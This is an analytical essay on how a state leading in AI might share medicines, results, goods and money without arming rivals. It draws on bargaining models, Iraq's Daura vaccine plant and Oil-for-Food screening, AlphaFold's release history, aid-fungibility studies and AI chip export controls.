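Abundance could raise V, because a richer leader has more to lose. Suppose displacement would leave it with an output of 5, however much it had before. Falling from 1,000 to 5 would be a loss of about 5.3 on the logarithmic scale, instead of 3. The security cost after the growth would then be 0.127 instead of 0.072, so the wide lead would still help, but less.

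There is historical support for the idea that higher stakes make the powerful more cautious. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask why some ruling elites in the nineteenth century blocked railways, factories and legal reforms that would have made their countries richer and given the elites more to tax. In their model, a new technology raises output, which makes citizens less inclined to replace the ruler, but it also causes turbulence that makes replacing him easier. If the turbulence has the bigger effect, he may block the technology, and he is more likely to do so when holding power brings him more wealth.

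In one version of this model, a ruler has 100 regiments and knows which two of his ten provinces are restless, so he can station 50 regiments in each of those two. After industrialisation he can't tell which provinces will be dangerous, so he has to put 10 in every province, and an uprising anywhere is more likely to succeed. A leader that spreads powerful technology around the world may face a similar problem, because it can't be sure which recipient will become a rival.

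Acemoglu and Robinson first suggested in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that groups that stand to lose political power are more likely to obstruct growth than groups that stand to lose money. Their best example is the British landed aristocracy, which supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land, because they expected to stay in power. A group that keeps its power can use it to take a share of the gains, but nobody can credibly promise to compensate a group after it has lost power.

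The same difficulty explains why a rival can't easily reassure the leader. China could sincerely promise never to use the gift against the United States. But once it had the power to challenge the United States, it could break that promise, just as the leader can break its own.

### Are half-secure leaders the worst at sharing?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's paper, elites block new technology when they are moderately secure, with enough power to stop change and enough to fear from it. Elites under strong political competition allow new technology because citizens will replace them if they don't, and firmly entrenched elites allow it because they have little to fear.

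They use this to explain why industry grew so unevenly. On an index of industrial output per person (Britain in 1900 = 100), Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, while Austria-Hungary rose only from 11 to 32 and Russia from 8 to 20. They argue that the British and German aristocracies were secure enough to let industry develop, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary controlled the state but feared revolution. Russia's rulers at first opposed even railways. Defeat in the Crimean War changed their minds, and the industrialisation that followed led to unrest in the cities and, in 1905, to the revolution they had feared.

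This is an interpretation of a few cases, and other differences between these countries surely played a part. States also differ from elites in that voters can't remove a state from its position in the world. Still, the sharing model shows a similar pattern, with the security cost greatest at a middle level of the leader's power. If the rival has a power of 2 and receives a fully convertible gift of 5, the cost peaks at about 0.91 when the leader's power is 4. The gift would then take the rival from half as strong as the leader to nearly twice as strong. The cost falls to 0.505 when the leader's power is 20 and to 0.072 when it is 200.

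So a leader that is only a little ahead has the strongest reason to hold back convertible benefits. It also needs its rivals' restraint the most. As its lead widens, both its fear of them and its need for their restraint decrease.

Pressure from a third state could instead make a half-secure leader more willing to share. Acemoglu and Robinson find that foreign threats often make elites more willing to allow growth, because a backward country is easier to invade. By the same logic, a leader worried about one rival might share generously with other countries to win them as allies.

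### How does extra strength turn into a threat?

The formula for p(x) is the model's weakest point. It sets a rival's chance of success equal to the rival's share of the two states' combined power, and nobody knows whether that would hold in a contest over AI.

The political scientist James Fearon studied this relationship in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In his model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and each state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. One state proposes a division each round, and the other accepts it or fights. A state that concedes territory therefore loses more than the land, because the concession also strengthens the other state in later bargaining.

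If each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, the weaker bargainer gives up a small slice in every round until it has nothing left. Each slice equals the harm fighting would do to that state, multiplied by the square of one minus its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it cares about the future. Suppose fighting would harm it as much as losing one round's enjoyment of all the territory, and its discount factor is 0.9. It then gives up 1 per cent of the whole territory in each round, so if it began with half, it has none after 50 rounds. It never fights, because each slice is just small enough that giving it up is no worse than war. The more it cares about the future, the smaller the slices it will give up. A leader that plans far ahead should likewise be more reluctant to share anything convertible.

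Fearon warns against treating this simple ratio as the natural case. If small changes in territory have little effect on the chance of winning, concessions from most starting points eventually stop at a stable division. If small changes have a large effect, the state that begins with the smaller share loses nearly everything. And if the chance jumps, for instance when one side gets across a mountain range, the states may go to war because neither can promise not to use the advantage.

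We can test the sharing model in the same way by raising each side's power to an exponent before taking the ratio, as Fearon does for his curved examples. An exponent of 1 gives the original formula. With 0.5, a small state has a fair chance against a much larger one, and with 2, the stronger side wins much more reliably. The table shows how much security the leader loses by giving the same fully convertible gift.

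| Exponent | Leader's power 20 | Leader's power 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.298 | 0.003 |

The rival's power is 2, so the leader is ten times as strong in the first column and a hundred times as strong in the second. If superior strength reliably wins, a leader with a hundredfold lead has almost nothing to fear, and the 0.005 loss in goods from the gift becomes the larger concern. If weak states can do serious damage, widening the lead from tenfold to a hundredfold only halves the security cost. So whether a wide lead makes convertibility unimportant depends on what kind of weapon the rival could build. A lead in drones or warships might keep the leader safe, but a lead may do little against a pathogen or a warhead that gets through. If the gift let the rival build one weapon with a 10 per cent chance of bringing the leader down at any size of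 lead, the security cost would stay at 0.3.

Taken literally, the ratio formula also implies that the leader should be more afraid of helping a weak state than a near-equal. At the starting point, the gift of 5 has a security cost of 0.505 if it goes to the rival with a power of 2, but only 0.214 if it goes to one with a power of 15. That could be right if the first few weapons matter most, but it seems wrong for a contest between large forces. With an exponent of 2 the order reverses, and the security cost is 0.298 for the weak rival and 0.420 for the near-equal.

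### More rivals, and rivals that change

The model has only one rival, and fear probably matters most in that setting. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but becomes much less important when there are more than two competitors. Applied to AI, this suggests that a second advanced country could make refusing to share pointless. If Beijing would supply what Washington withheld, Washington's gift would harm its security only to the extent that it gave the recipient more power than Beijing's would.

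The model also treats convertibility as fixed, although the recipient partly chooses it when it decides how much to spend on arms. In *Arming in the global economy*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020) analyse two adversaries that can trade with each other. Trade reduces each one's incentive to arm, given how much the other arms. Opening up trade also reduces their total arming, although one of them may arm more if their resources are not similar.

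That effect works through the prices of traded goods, so it doesn't carry over directly to gifts. But a rival that receives valuable benefits every year, and expects to lose them if it threatens the leader, may also decide to spend less of the money they free up on arms. The promise itself would then make the benefits less convertible into military power. The leader would have to believe in advance that the rival would respond this way, and a nervous government may not.

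### Refusing a gift that carries no power

Even when convertibility is zero, a leader might refuse to share for reasons other than fear of a challenge. Its government may enjoy being richer than everyone else or object to helping a regime it considers evil, or its voters may not want to pay for foreigners. After the tenfold growth, a harmless gift requires an R of only 0.005, but a leader that dislikes the recipient may still break its promise.

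The model can include such motives if we add one more term, K, to the costs on the right of the formula. K would cover whatever the leader dislikes about giving, apart from the price and the danger. It needn't shrink as the leader gets richer, and it could even grow if the leader comes to value the gap itself and each shipment narrows it. K can also be negative, because generosity earns admiration. A government that wants status might pay for hospitals abroad to be thanked for them.

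Powell's argument is somewhat reassuring, because concern for relative gains that comes from insecurity should fade when the insecurity does. A wish to be ahead for its own sake won't fade with it. The model assumes that the leader has no such wish, so we can't use it to learn how common the wish is among real governments.

Ideology is harder to place than status because it can raise V as well as K. A government that sees the rival's system as evil may fear being displaced by it, which raises V, and may also hate to see that system's citizens better off, which raises K. Reducing the gift's convertibility to zero removes only the effect of the fear, because V then drops out of the formula.

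We can partly tell these motives apart by looking at whom the leader refuses. A leader motivated by fear should withhold convertible benefits from states that could threaten it, but still send vaccines to poor countries with no prospect of challenging anyone. If the leader refuses those countries too, even though helping them would cost it very little, fear is a poor explanation, and making the benefits harder to convert into power won't change its mind.

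## Can medicines and other finished goods be shared safely?

A leader that fears its rivals should look for benefits they can't turn into weapons, and medicine seems the obvious place to start. A course of antibiotics is used up in curing one infection, and it is hard to see how it could help anyone threaten a superpower, except by saving the recipient's health budget some money. But sharing a medicine could mean sharing the pills, the instructions for making them, or a factory that makes them, and these give the recipient very different amounts of power.

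### Doses, recipes and factories

Suppose the leader's AI has designed a drug that cures tuberculosis. The leader could make the drug at home and ship doses. If it later stopped shipping them, the recipient's stock would run out. Doses have few other uses, but an army can treat its soldiers with them. A competent chemist can also often work out what is in a pill, as makers of generic drugs do.

The leader could instead share the *recipe*, meaning full instructions for making the drug, along with legal permission to use them. It could cancel the permission later, but the recipients would still know how to make the drug. The countries that most need help can do little with a recipe because they lack a drug industry, while a rival with a large one could start production quickly and might apply some of the steps to other products.

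The most generous option is a *factory* with trained staff. The recipient gets machines, a working process, and people who can fix breakdowns and teach others. The leader can call its own engineers home and stop sending spare parts, but the recipient keeps the building and the skills.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient gains | What the leader can withdraw | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
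| Doses | Treatment for a set number of patients | Future shipments | Few |
| Recipe and permission | Know-how for one product | The permission, but not the know-how | Related products, if the recipient has the industry |
| Factory and trained staff | Lasting ability to produce | Parts, supplies and foreign engineers | Whatever the machines and staff can make |

A state that had to rely on doses would have good reason to ask for the factory instead. Iraq got one.

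### The vaccine plant at Daura

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a foreign company built and handed over a complete plant at Daura, on the south-western edge of Baghdad, to make a vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which is endemic among Iraq's livestock. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), the UN weapons inspectors' account of their work, calls the plant legitimate.

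Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and wanted more biological weapons quickly. Its weapons programme took over the vaccine plant, stopped making vaccine and produced botulinum toxin there before the end of the year. The plant needed only minor changes, and converting it took only months once the government had decided to do so. A supplier that had watched it make only vaccine for most of the 1980s could easily have concluded that conversion would take a very long time.

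Export controls made the civilian plant more attractive to Iraq's weapons programme. Until the mid-1980s, no international controls covered the sale of biological equipment with both civilian and military uses. Western governments introduced them after UN investigators found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. When Iraq tried to buy large production equipment for a dedicated weapons site in 1988, the suppliers couldn't get export licences. According to UNMOVIC, the programme then took most of its equipment from facilities that had already acquired it for legitimate purposes.

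After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council created an inspection body, UNSCOM, with unprecedented rights to go anywhere in the country. Its inspectors visited Daura repeatedly from September 1991. They saw that the plant could make biological agents, but noticed no change to its original design and concluded that it was what Iraq said it was. Iraq had cleaned its production sites before the first biological team arrived, and the inspectors did not sample the equipment extensively. Iraq admitted what it had done at Daura only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons industries, defected.

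The inspectors then had the equipment used by the weapons programme destroyed. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) describes how they disabled the air-handling system at a plant called Al Manal, apparently the one at Daura, and took equipment from it to Iraq's main biological weapons site, where they destroyed it. Undoing the transfer took a lost war, years of inspections and a defector, and it left Iraq's farmers with a damaged vaccine plant.

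We can't judge from one plant how often this happens, and Saddam Hussein's government was an unusually aggressive recipient. Inspection also worked better than the story of Daura suggests. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq resumed its biological weapons work after 1991, and credited monitoring with keeping the banned programmes from reviving while inspectors were present. A leader could therefore send vaccine factories on condition that its inspectors went too. A small recipient might accept that, but a rival with the power to refuse probably would not. Even with full access, inspectors could not tell from a machine alone whether it was part of a weapons programme, because all equipment for producing biological agents also has legitimate uses.

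### Screening everything Iraq bought

The Security Council also had to decide which finished goods Iraq could have. It had imposed a trade embargo in August 1990 and kept it in place after the war to make Iraq give up its banned weapons. Without income from oil, Iraq couldn't import enough food and medicine, and living conditions worsened sharply between 1991 and 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*.

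In April 1995 the Council set up the Oil-for-Food programme. Iraq sold oil, the buyers paid into an account controlled by the UN, and Iraq used the money to order goods that the UN had approved. This partly solved the problem of cash, because the government never held the money from these sales. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which ran the scheme, reports that Iraq sold about $65 billion of oil, and that about $31 billion of goods were delivered between March 1997 and November 2003. From December 2000, 72 per cent of the revenue went to humanitarian needs, 25 per cent went to war reparations, and the rest paid for administration and weapons inspections.

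A committee of all fifteen Council members screened the contracts, and any member could put an order on hold by withholding its consent. In July 2002, the United Nations counted 2,172 contracts on hold, worth about $5.4 billion. Of that, $4.6 billion was for humanitarian supplies and the rest was for oil equipment.

In May that year, the Council reversed the default by adopting Resolution 1409, which introduced a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses. Experts from UNMOVIC, which had succeeded UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked each contract against the list. The committee considered only the listed items, and contracts without any went through without it. The experts also reviewed the contracts already on hold. The UN Security Council (2003) committee described the change as easing humanitarian supplies while tightening control of dual-use goods. The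 new procedure took effect on 15 July, and the first 14 contracts to come off hold were worth $7.62 million, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002).

The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* (2003) gives the results after six months.

| Outcome by 10 January 2003 | Contracts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Processed | 4,838 | almost $9 billion |
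| Approved, with no listed item | 3,456 | about $4.6 billion |
| Waiting for technical details from the supplier | 1,186 | about $3.6 billion |
| Found to contain a listed item | 207 | $667 million |
| Denied by the committee, pending appeal | 53 | $172 million |
| Rejected for a high risk of military use | 9 | $23.5 million |

The approvals included 999 contracts, worth more than $1.7 billion, that the committee had previously held up. So nearly a third of the money on hold in July was for orders that contained nothing on the list. The nine contracts rejected outright made up about a quarter of 1 per cent of the total value.

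The low rejection rate may understate Iraq's interest in weapons. Experts had not yet assessed two-fifths of the orders by value, and a government that wanted parts for a weapon was unlikely to order them through the UN if it could smuggle them. Still, the figures show how much a screener can block for no reason when every order needs unanimous consent.

### The cost of over-caution

The philosopher Joy Gordon, who has studied the committee's confidential records, writes in *Sanctioning Death in Iraq* that American officials held up child vaccines, water pipes and equipment for processing powdered milk. They also worried that Iraq might use the hydraulic lift on a dump truck to position a missile for launch. The United States blocked ambulances because they carried vacuum flasks that might keep biological materials cool, according to *Invisible War*, a Times Higher Education review of Gordon's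 book of the same name. The reviewer had seen shop windows full of vacuum flasks in Baghdad in 2002.

Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the committee in 1999 and 2000, suggested overlooking a very remote military risk when a long delay would be disastrous for public health. The Americans refused to accept even the slightest risk. Gordon traces this partly to how Washington divided the work. Weapons experts looked for ways Iraq could misuse each item, and political officers had little standing to overrule them. One State Department official told her that weighing the humanitarian consequences "was not our job".

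Van Walsum's proposal amounts to weighing a shipment's benefit against its expected harm. Suppose a shipment of laboratory equipment would bring Iraqi patients a benefit of 10, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the government will divert it to a weapon that does harm of 200. The expected harm is 2, so the shipment should go. If Iraq can buy the same equipment in a shop, blocking the shipment prevents no harm. But if the officials count a foreign patient's welfare at a tenth of their own people's safety, the benefit shrinks to 1 and they should block it. If they don't count the patients at all, any risk above zero is enough to block it, which is close to the rule van Walsum encountered.

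The holds were not the only cause of Iraqi suffering. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002) attributes shortages of laboratory reagents and of drugs given before anaesthesia to the committee's fears about dual use. But it attributes shortages of cancer drugs partly to the Iraqi government, which had set aside too little money for them. The government had also suspended oil exports for 30 days, which cost the programme more than $1.2 billion. By January 2003, approved contracts worth $4.4 billion were unfunded, so much of what Iraq lacked would have been missing even without the holds.

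The goods that did arrive made a large difference. The monthly ration rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 kilocalories per person per day between 1996 and 2002, and the proportion of underweight children under five in central and southern Iraq fell from 23 to 10 per cent. *The Truth About Sanctions Against Iraq* (Welch, 2002) describes the fierce argument at the time over how much the sanctions had raised child mortality.

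Margaret O'Brien Steinfels, in a reply published with Gordon's article, argued that the real choice in the 1990s was between sanctions and war with a ruler who had gassed his own citizens and invaded his neighbours. She also pointed out that the sanctions had worked, since Iraq turned out in 2003 to have no banned weapons and a weak army. This is a strong defence of having sanctions, but it doesn't justify holding up ambulances or banning vacuum flasks, which contributes far less to disarmament than banning missile parts.

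A leader sharing AI's benefits would have an easier job than the committee, because it would choose what to send instead of reviewing whatever a hostile government ordered. But it would probably give the review to similar agencies, and officials who are blamed for diverted shipments but not for withheld ones will tend to say no. One possible remedy, based on the Goods Review List, is to publish a list of what is forbidden and let everything else through.

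### Giving away the answers and keeping the tool

Scientific results are finished goods that never run out. Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, and what a protein does depends on its shape. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Alphabet's laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence. In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of AlphaFold's predictions. A year later the database held more than 200 million, covering almost every known protein.

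A researcher in Nairobi can look up a malaria protein in the AlphaFold database without paying or asking permission. DeepMind can't withdraw what people have downloaded, and its licence lets anyone use the predictions for any purpose. But the database contains only predictions for the proteins DeepMind chose to run. Someone who has designed a new protein and wants to know its shape needs the tool itself. In 2021 they could get it, because DeepMind also released AlphaFold's code and weights.

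DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which can predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. When DeepMind published it in *Nature* in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial research, with a daily limit and a short menu of drug-like molecules. A company could not test its own drug candidates. DeepMind had a commercial reason for these limits, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to design medicines. After many scientists protested, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024, and offered the weights to academics who applied and agreed not to use them commercially.

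By then others had built their own versions. The Chinese company Baidu released one in August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery followed in September. In November a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could use freely, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, produced another. Holding back the weights gave DeepMind a lead of three to six months, depending on which version counts as a match.

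They could catch up so quickly because DeepMind had kept the weights but published the method in detail, and most of the training data came from a public archive of protein shapes that scientists had determined by experiment. The computing power required was also within reach of a university group with a sponsor. A leader that kept its methods secret, and whose models needed far more compute, could expect to hold its lead for longer.

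Isomorphic Labs seems to have drawn that conclusion. In February 2026 it described a newer drug-design system, which it said was much more accurate than AlphaFold 3, but kept the method private. In June 2025 DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts how stretches of DNA control genes, to scientists as a free service for non-commercial use, running on DeepMind's own computers.

Results can also help to build the next tool. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on protein shapes that an earlier AlphaFold had predicted, and the terms of the AlphaFold 3 website forbade using its output to train competing systems. Sharing finished answers can therefore share some of the ability to produce them, although a database of proteins is far from being a general-purpose AI.

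Publishing results appeals to a leader in AI because everyone benefits while the leader keeps the tool to itself. It could run its best system on a list of neglected diseases and publish each promising drug. But it would also decide which diseases came first, and a country whose main concern was missing from the list would need a tool of its own to do anything about it.

### How much medicine is there to share?

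By the end of 2025, no major regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from the start, although discussions of benefit sharing tend to assume that AI will produce many cures. The few candidates closest to reaching patients are promising.

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a company with roots in Hong Kong and the United States, used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial was small and short and mainly tested safety, so larger trials might not confirm the benefit.

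Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had got further, succeeding in two large late-stage trials. Its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, announced the results in December 2025 and said it planned to apply for approval. The drug came from a computing platform that relies heavily on simulated physics as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Isomorphic Labs, which has agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, had hoped to begin its first human trials by the end of 2025, but the trials were delayed.

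None of these drugs belongs to a government. If the United States were the leader, it could buy doses of Takeda's pill for Kenya like any other customer, but it couldn't order a Japanese company to give away the recipe. To share the medicines its own companies design, it would have to pay for them, tax the companies, or override their patents. Once patents expire, competitors can make the drugs anyway, so the promise only lets them start sooner.

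As with weapons, faster design shortens only part of the wait. If a drug takes four years to find and seven to test and approve, finding it ten times as fast cuts the total from eleven years to 7.4. The time spent on testing depends on how quickly researchers can recruit patients and how long doctors must watch them. AI might still bring very large gains by finding drugs that work more often, or drugs that nobody would otherwise have looked for. The evidence so far doesn't show how large those gains would be, and a recipient asked to give up something valuable for future cures should discount them for that uncertainty.

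### Goods that make other goods

Medicines are good candidates for sharing because patients use them up. A machine tool, which cuts and shapes metal, by contrast works for decades, and its owner chooses what it makes. A lathe that makes tractor parts can also make missile parts. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq bought some of the machine tools for its missile projects through its Ministry of Industry because that ministry's purchases looked civilian.

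Inspectors could not settle the question by looking at such machines. Iraq insisted for years that certain production equipment had nothing to do with banned missiles. UNSCOM investigated from 1993, and in July 1995 it had the equipment destroyed or disabled over Iraq's strong protest. That November, Iraq conceded that it had bought and used the equipment for those missiles. Machines can also be moved to other countries. In spring 2005, two years after the American invasion ended the inspections, UNMOVIC (2005) was still trying to learn from Iraq's neighbours whether equipment it had once monitored had turned up there.

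Machine tools did not make Iraq self-sufficient in missiles, however. It never learned to make whole liquid-fuel engines or the gyroscopes and accelerometers that guide missiles, so it had to import the crucial parts. UNMOVIC concludes that export controls on guidance components are essential to stopping the spread of missiles. The leader might therefore be able to share ordinary machines and withhold a few parts that are very hard to make, though there are fewer such parts as the machines become more capable.

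Power equipment is even harder to confine to civilian purposes, because the same electricity can run a hospital, a shell factory or a data centre. In Gordon's account, the American government believed that Iraq could rebuild its army if it had working electricity, water and transport, so it wanted to keep all of them in ruins. By the end, she writes, the committee was blocking $5 billion of goods, mostly for power generation and other infrastructure. The fear was logical, but the policy denied a whole population clean water and light. A recipient that wants its own AI can use power for it only if it also has chips, so a leader that controls the chips can share turbines more freely.

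General-purpose robots would combine all these difficulties. A robot that can cook, nurse and lay bricks can also assemble drones, and it may be able to build more robots. Suppose the leader gives a recipient 1,000 robots, which do civilian work and also build enough new robots to increase their number by half each year. The recipient has about 7,600 after five years and about 58,000 after ten. If it then moves a tenth of them into arms factories, nearly six times as many robots as the leader gave will be making weapons. Convertibility, measured against the value of the original gift, can therefore be greater than 1. In the earlier model, a fully convertible gift of 5 had a security cost of 0.505. A convertibility of 2 would raise that to 0.85.

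The growth would slow if the robots needed motors or chips that only the leader could supply, and the leader could keep it that way. The leader could also run the AI that controls the robots on its own computers and refuse to let the robots do military work. It would then be sharing a service it could cut off rather than a finished good. If the AI ran inside each robot, its weights would leave the country with the robot.

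The leader could avoid much of this by sending the robots to build a hospital and then bringing them home. The recipient would get a building that is of little use for making weapons, but would still need the leader to build the next one.

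## Can wealth be shared without paying for a rival's AI?

Money leaves the recipient the most choice, which also makes it the easiest benefit to turn into something the leader fears. A government that receives a hospital built by the leader's robots has to ask again when it wants another. With money, it could hire its own builders or build a school instead. Rich countries have given poorer governments money for stated purposes for decades, so there is evidence about how much of it is spent on other things.

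### Aid that leaks

*A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) examines cheap loans that donors had earmarked for particular parts of a government's budget, such as farming or roads. Its yearly data cover 1971 to 1990 and are detailed enough to trace the loans by sector in 14 developing countries.

The method compares how farm spending responds to an extra dollar of the government's own money, for instance from taxes, and to an extra dollar of farm loans. A government spends a few cents of its own extra dollar on farming. If the loan dollar also raises farm spending by only those few cents, the government has treated the loan as ordinary income, and the loan is fully fungible (a share of 1). If farm spending rises by a whole dollar, the fungible share is 0. The share should lie between 0 and 1, though estimates from so few countries can fall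 outside that range. The standard error in the table shows how uncertain each estimate is.

| Sector that received the loan | Fungible share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and communications | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Agriculture | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Education | −0.60 | 1.58 |
| Health | 1.33 | 1.18 |

Governments treated farm loans and about two-thirds of energy loans as money they could spend on anything, but they spent transport loans on transport. The figures for education and health are too uncertain to support a conclusion, although Feyzioglu and colleagues count education among the sectors where governments diverted loans, based on a second set of estimates. They aren't sure why transport was different. Donors often required the government to pay part of the cost of a transport project, and a government can't easily build half a railway and spend the rest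 of the loan elsewhere.

The results also depend on which countries are sampled. In the 14 countries, a dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents. In a larger group of 38, it raised spending by only 33 cents. The authors conclude that governments used the rest to keep taxes down.

They found no sign that the loans paid for armies, but their test could easily have missed such an effect. They also estimated that governments spent about 11 cents of each extra dollar of their own on defence. If governments can use farm loans as freely as their own money, about 11 cents of each dollar lent should go to defence too. The direct estimate for farm loans was 21 cents, with a standard error of about 32 cents, so the data fit 11 cents about as well as zero.

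If 11 cents of every freed dollar go to arms, convertibility is about 0.11 for farm loans, 0.07 for energy loans and 0.01 for transport loans. So the 0.1 we assumed earlier for medicines was a reasonable guess, at least for governments like these.

### Does aid buy arms?

Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, modelled military spending around the world from 1960 to 1999 and concluded that aid raises it. They estimated that when aid rises by one percentage point of national income, military spending rises by about 3.3 per cent. For a country that spends 3 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, that is an extra 0.1 per cent of national income, or about ten cents for each dollar of aid.

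Ten cents in the dollar can still be a large part of a small army's budget. In *The Bottom Billion* (2007), Collier concluded that aid was inadvertently paying for about 40 per cent of Africa's military spending. In an earlier working paper, *Military Expenditure*, Collier and Hoeffler estimated that an initial rise in one country's military spending more than doubles once that country and its neighbour have finished reacting to each other. A leader that pays one government may therefore start a minor arms race between that government and its neighbour.

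Cause and effect are hard to establish here. A donor may cut aid to a government that is arming, or raise it for an ally under attack, so aid and military spending can rise together or move in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to leakage. Collier and Hoeffler tried to solve this by using the part of aid that depends on a recipient's political, cultural and geographic closeness to the big donors. Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubt that this works, because a country close to a powerful donor may expect protection and so keep a smaller army.

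Langlotz and Potrafke instead used divisions within donor governments to estimate how aid affects military spending. Divided governments tend to spend more, including on aid, and the extra money goes mostly to countries that usually receive it, regardless of their military activity. Using data on 124 recipients from 1975 to 2012, and excluding a few extreme cases such as Liberia, they found no overall effect. But aid did raise military spending in countries that depended heavily on it and were prone to conflict.

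The type of government may matter too. Kono and Montinola (2012), in *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid*, studied 109 countries from 1960 to 2004 and found that aid raised military spending in autocracies but not in democracies. They argue that autocrats stay in power by rewarding a small group of supporters, which usually includes soldiers. Langlotz and Potrafke have the same doubts about this study's method as about Collier and Hoeffler's. They also describe older research on eight major recipients of American aid, which found that the aid was highly fungible and was accompanied by higher military spending.

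I put more weight on Langlotz and Potrafke's result than on the earlier ones because their method is better at separating cause from effect. Their evidence suggests that giving money to a peaceful government that doesn't depend on aid is fairly safe, but giving it to a fragile government at war is not.

A donor could try to keep its aid from freeing up the recipient's own money for other uses by requiring the recipient to spend the aid on top of what it spent before. Feyzioglu and colleagues explain why this is difficult. A poor government's income swings from year to year, so last year's budget is a bad guide to what it would have spent without the aid. Several donors may be paying at once, and some aid never passes through the budget. They recommend tying aid to an agreed plan for the whole budget instead of to single projects. For a leader in AI, that would mean agreeing on the recipient's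 defence budget as well, which Kenya might accept but China would not.

### Can money buy AI?

Aid studies measure money spent on soldiers and ordinary weapons, which almost any government can buy. An advanced AI system is harder to buy because it requires chips, engineers and electricity, and the best chips are not for sale to everyone. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

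The barrier works because very few companies can make these chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI in future, points out that a handful of factories produce virtually all of them. Those factories rely on a few suppliers for their memory chips and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Even a rival with unlimited money can't buy what these companies aren't allowed to sell it.

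Suppose a rival receives a gift of 10 and spends a quarter of it on AI. If it could buy chips at the normal price, it would get 2.5 worth of compute, and the gift's convertibility into AI would be 0.25. If it had to buy smuggled chips at twice the price, it would get 1.25 worth, and convertibility would be 0.125. If the number of chips it could get was fixed, the extra money would only push up the price, and convertibility would be close to zero while the limit lasted, though the rival could still spend the money on missiles.

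The barrier has three weak points, and the first is that the leader can loosen it through its own trade policy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip but far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the controls. A rule the following month let officials approve sales case by case and capped them at half the volume sold to American customers, which is still a lot of compute. While such sales continue, China can spend money the leader shares on chips at close to the normal price.

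The second weak point is smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled goods directly. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including some H200s.

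Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The central estimate for one year's smuggling would be enough to train at least one such model if a single developer had all the chips, though they more likely went to many buyers. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, sometimes only a single small group. Smugglers could easily supply enough for a rival to run a model whose weights it has stolen or a company has published.

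The third weak point is China's own production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia sells millions of better ones a year. Kessler warned Congress not to take much comfort from Huawei's low output, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. Beijing was also discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's weaker chips, so their money went to Chinese manufacturers.

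Money matters most here because building a chip industry is expensive. A recipient that can't use a gift to buy chips this year can use it to build factories that will make them later.

### How long could the barrier last?

Barnett gives reasons to expect the hardware advantage to last. Chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But China may need less time. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a working prototype of the machine that prints the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The government wanted the machine to make usable chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A prototype is a long way from a factory that makes chips reliably and cheaply, but these dates are close enough to matter to a leader that plans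 to share wealth for decades.

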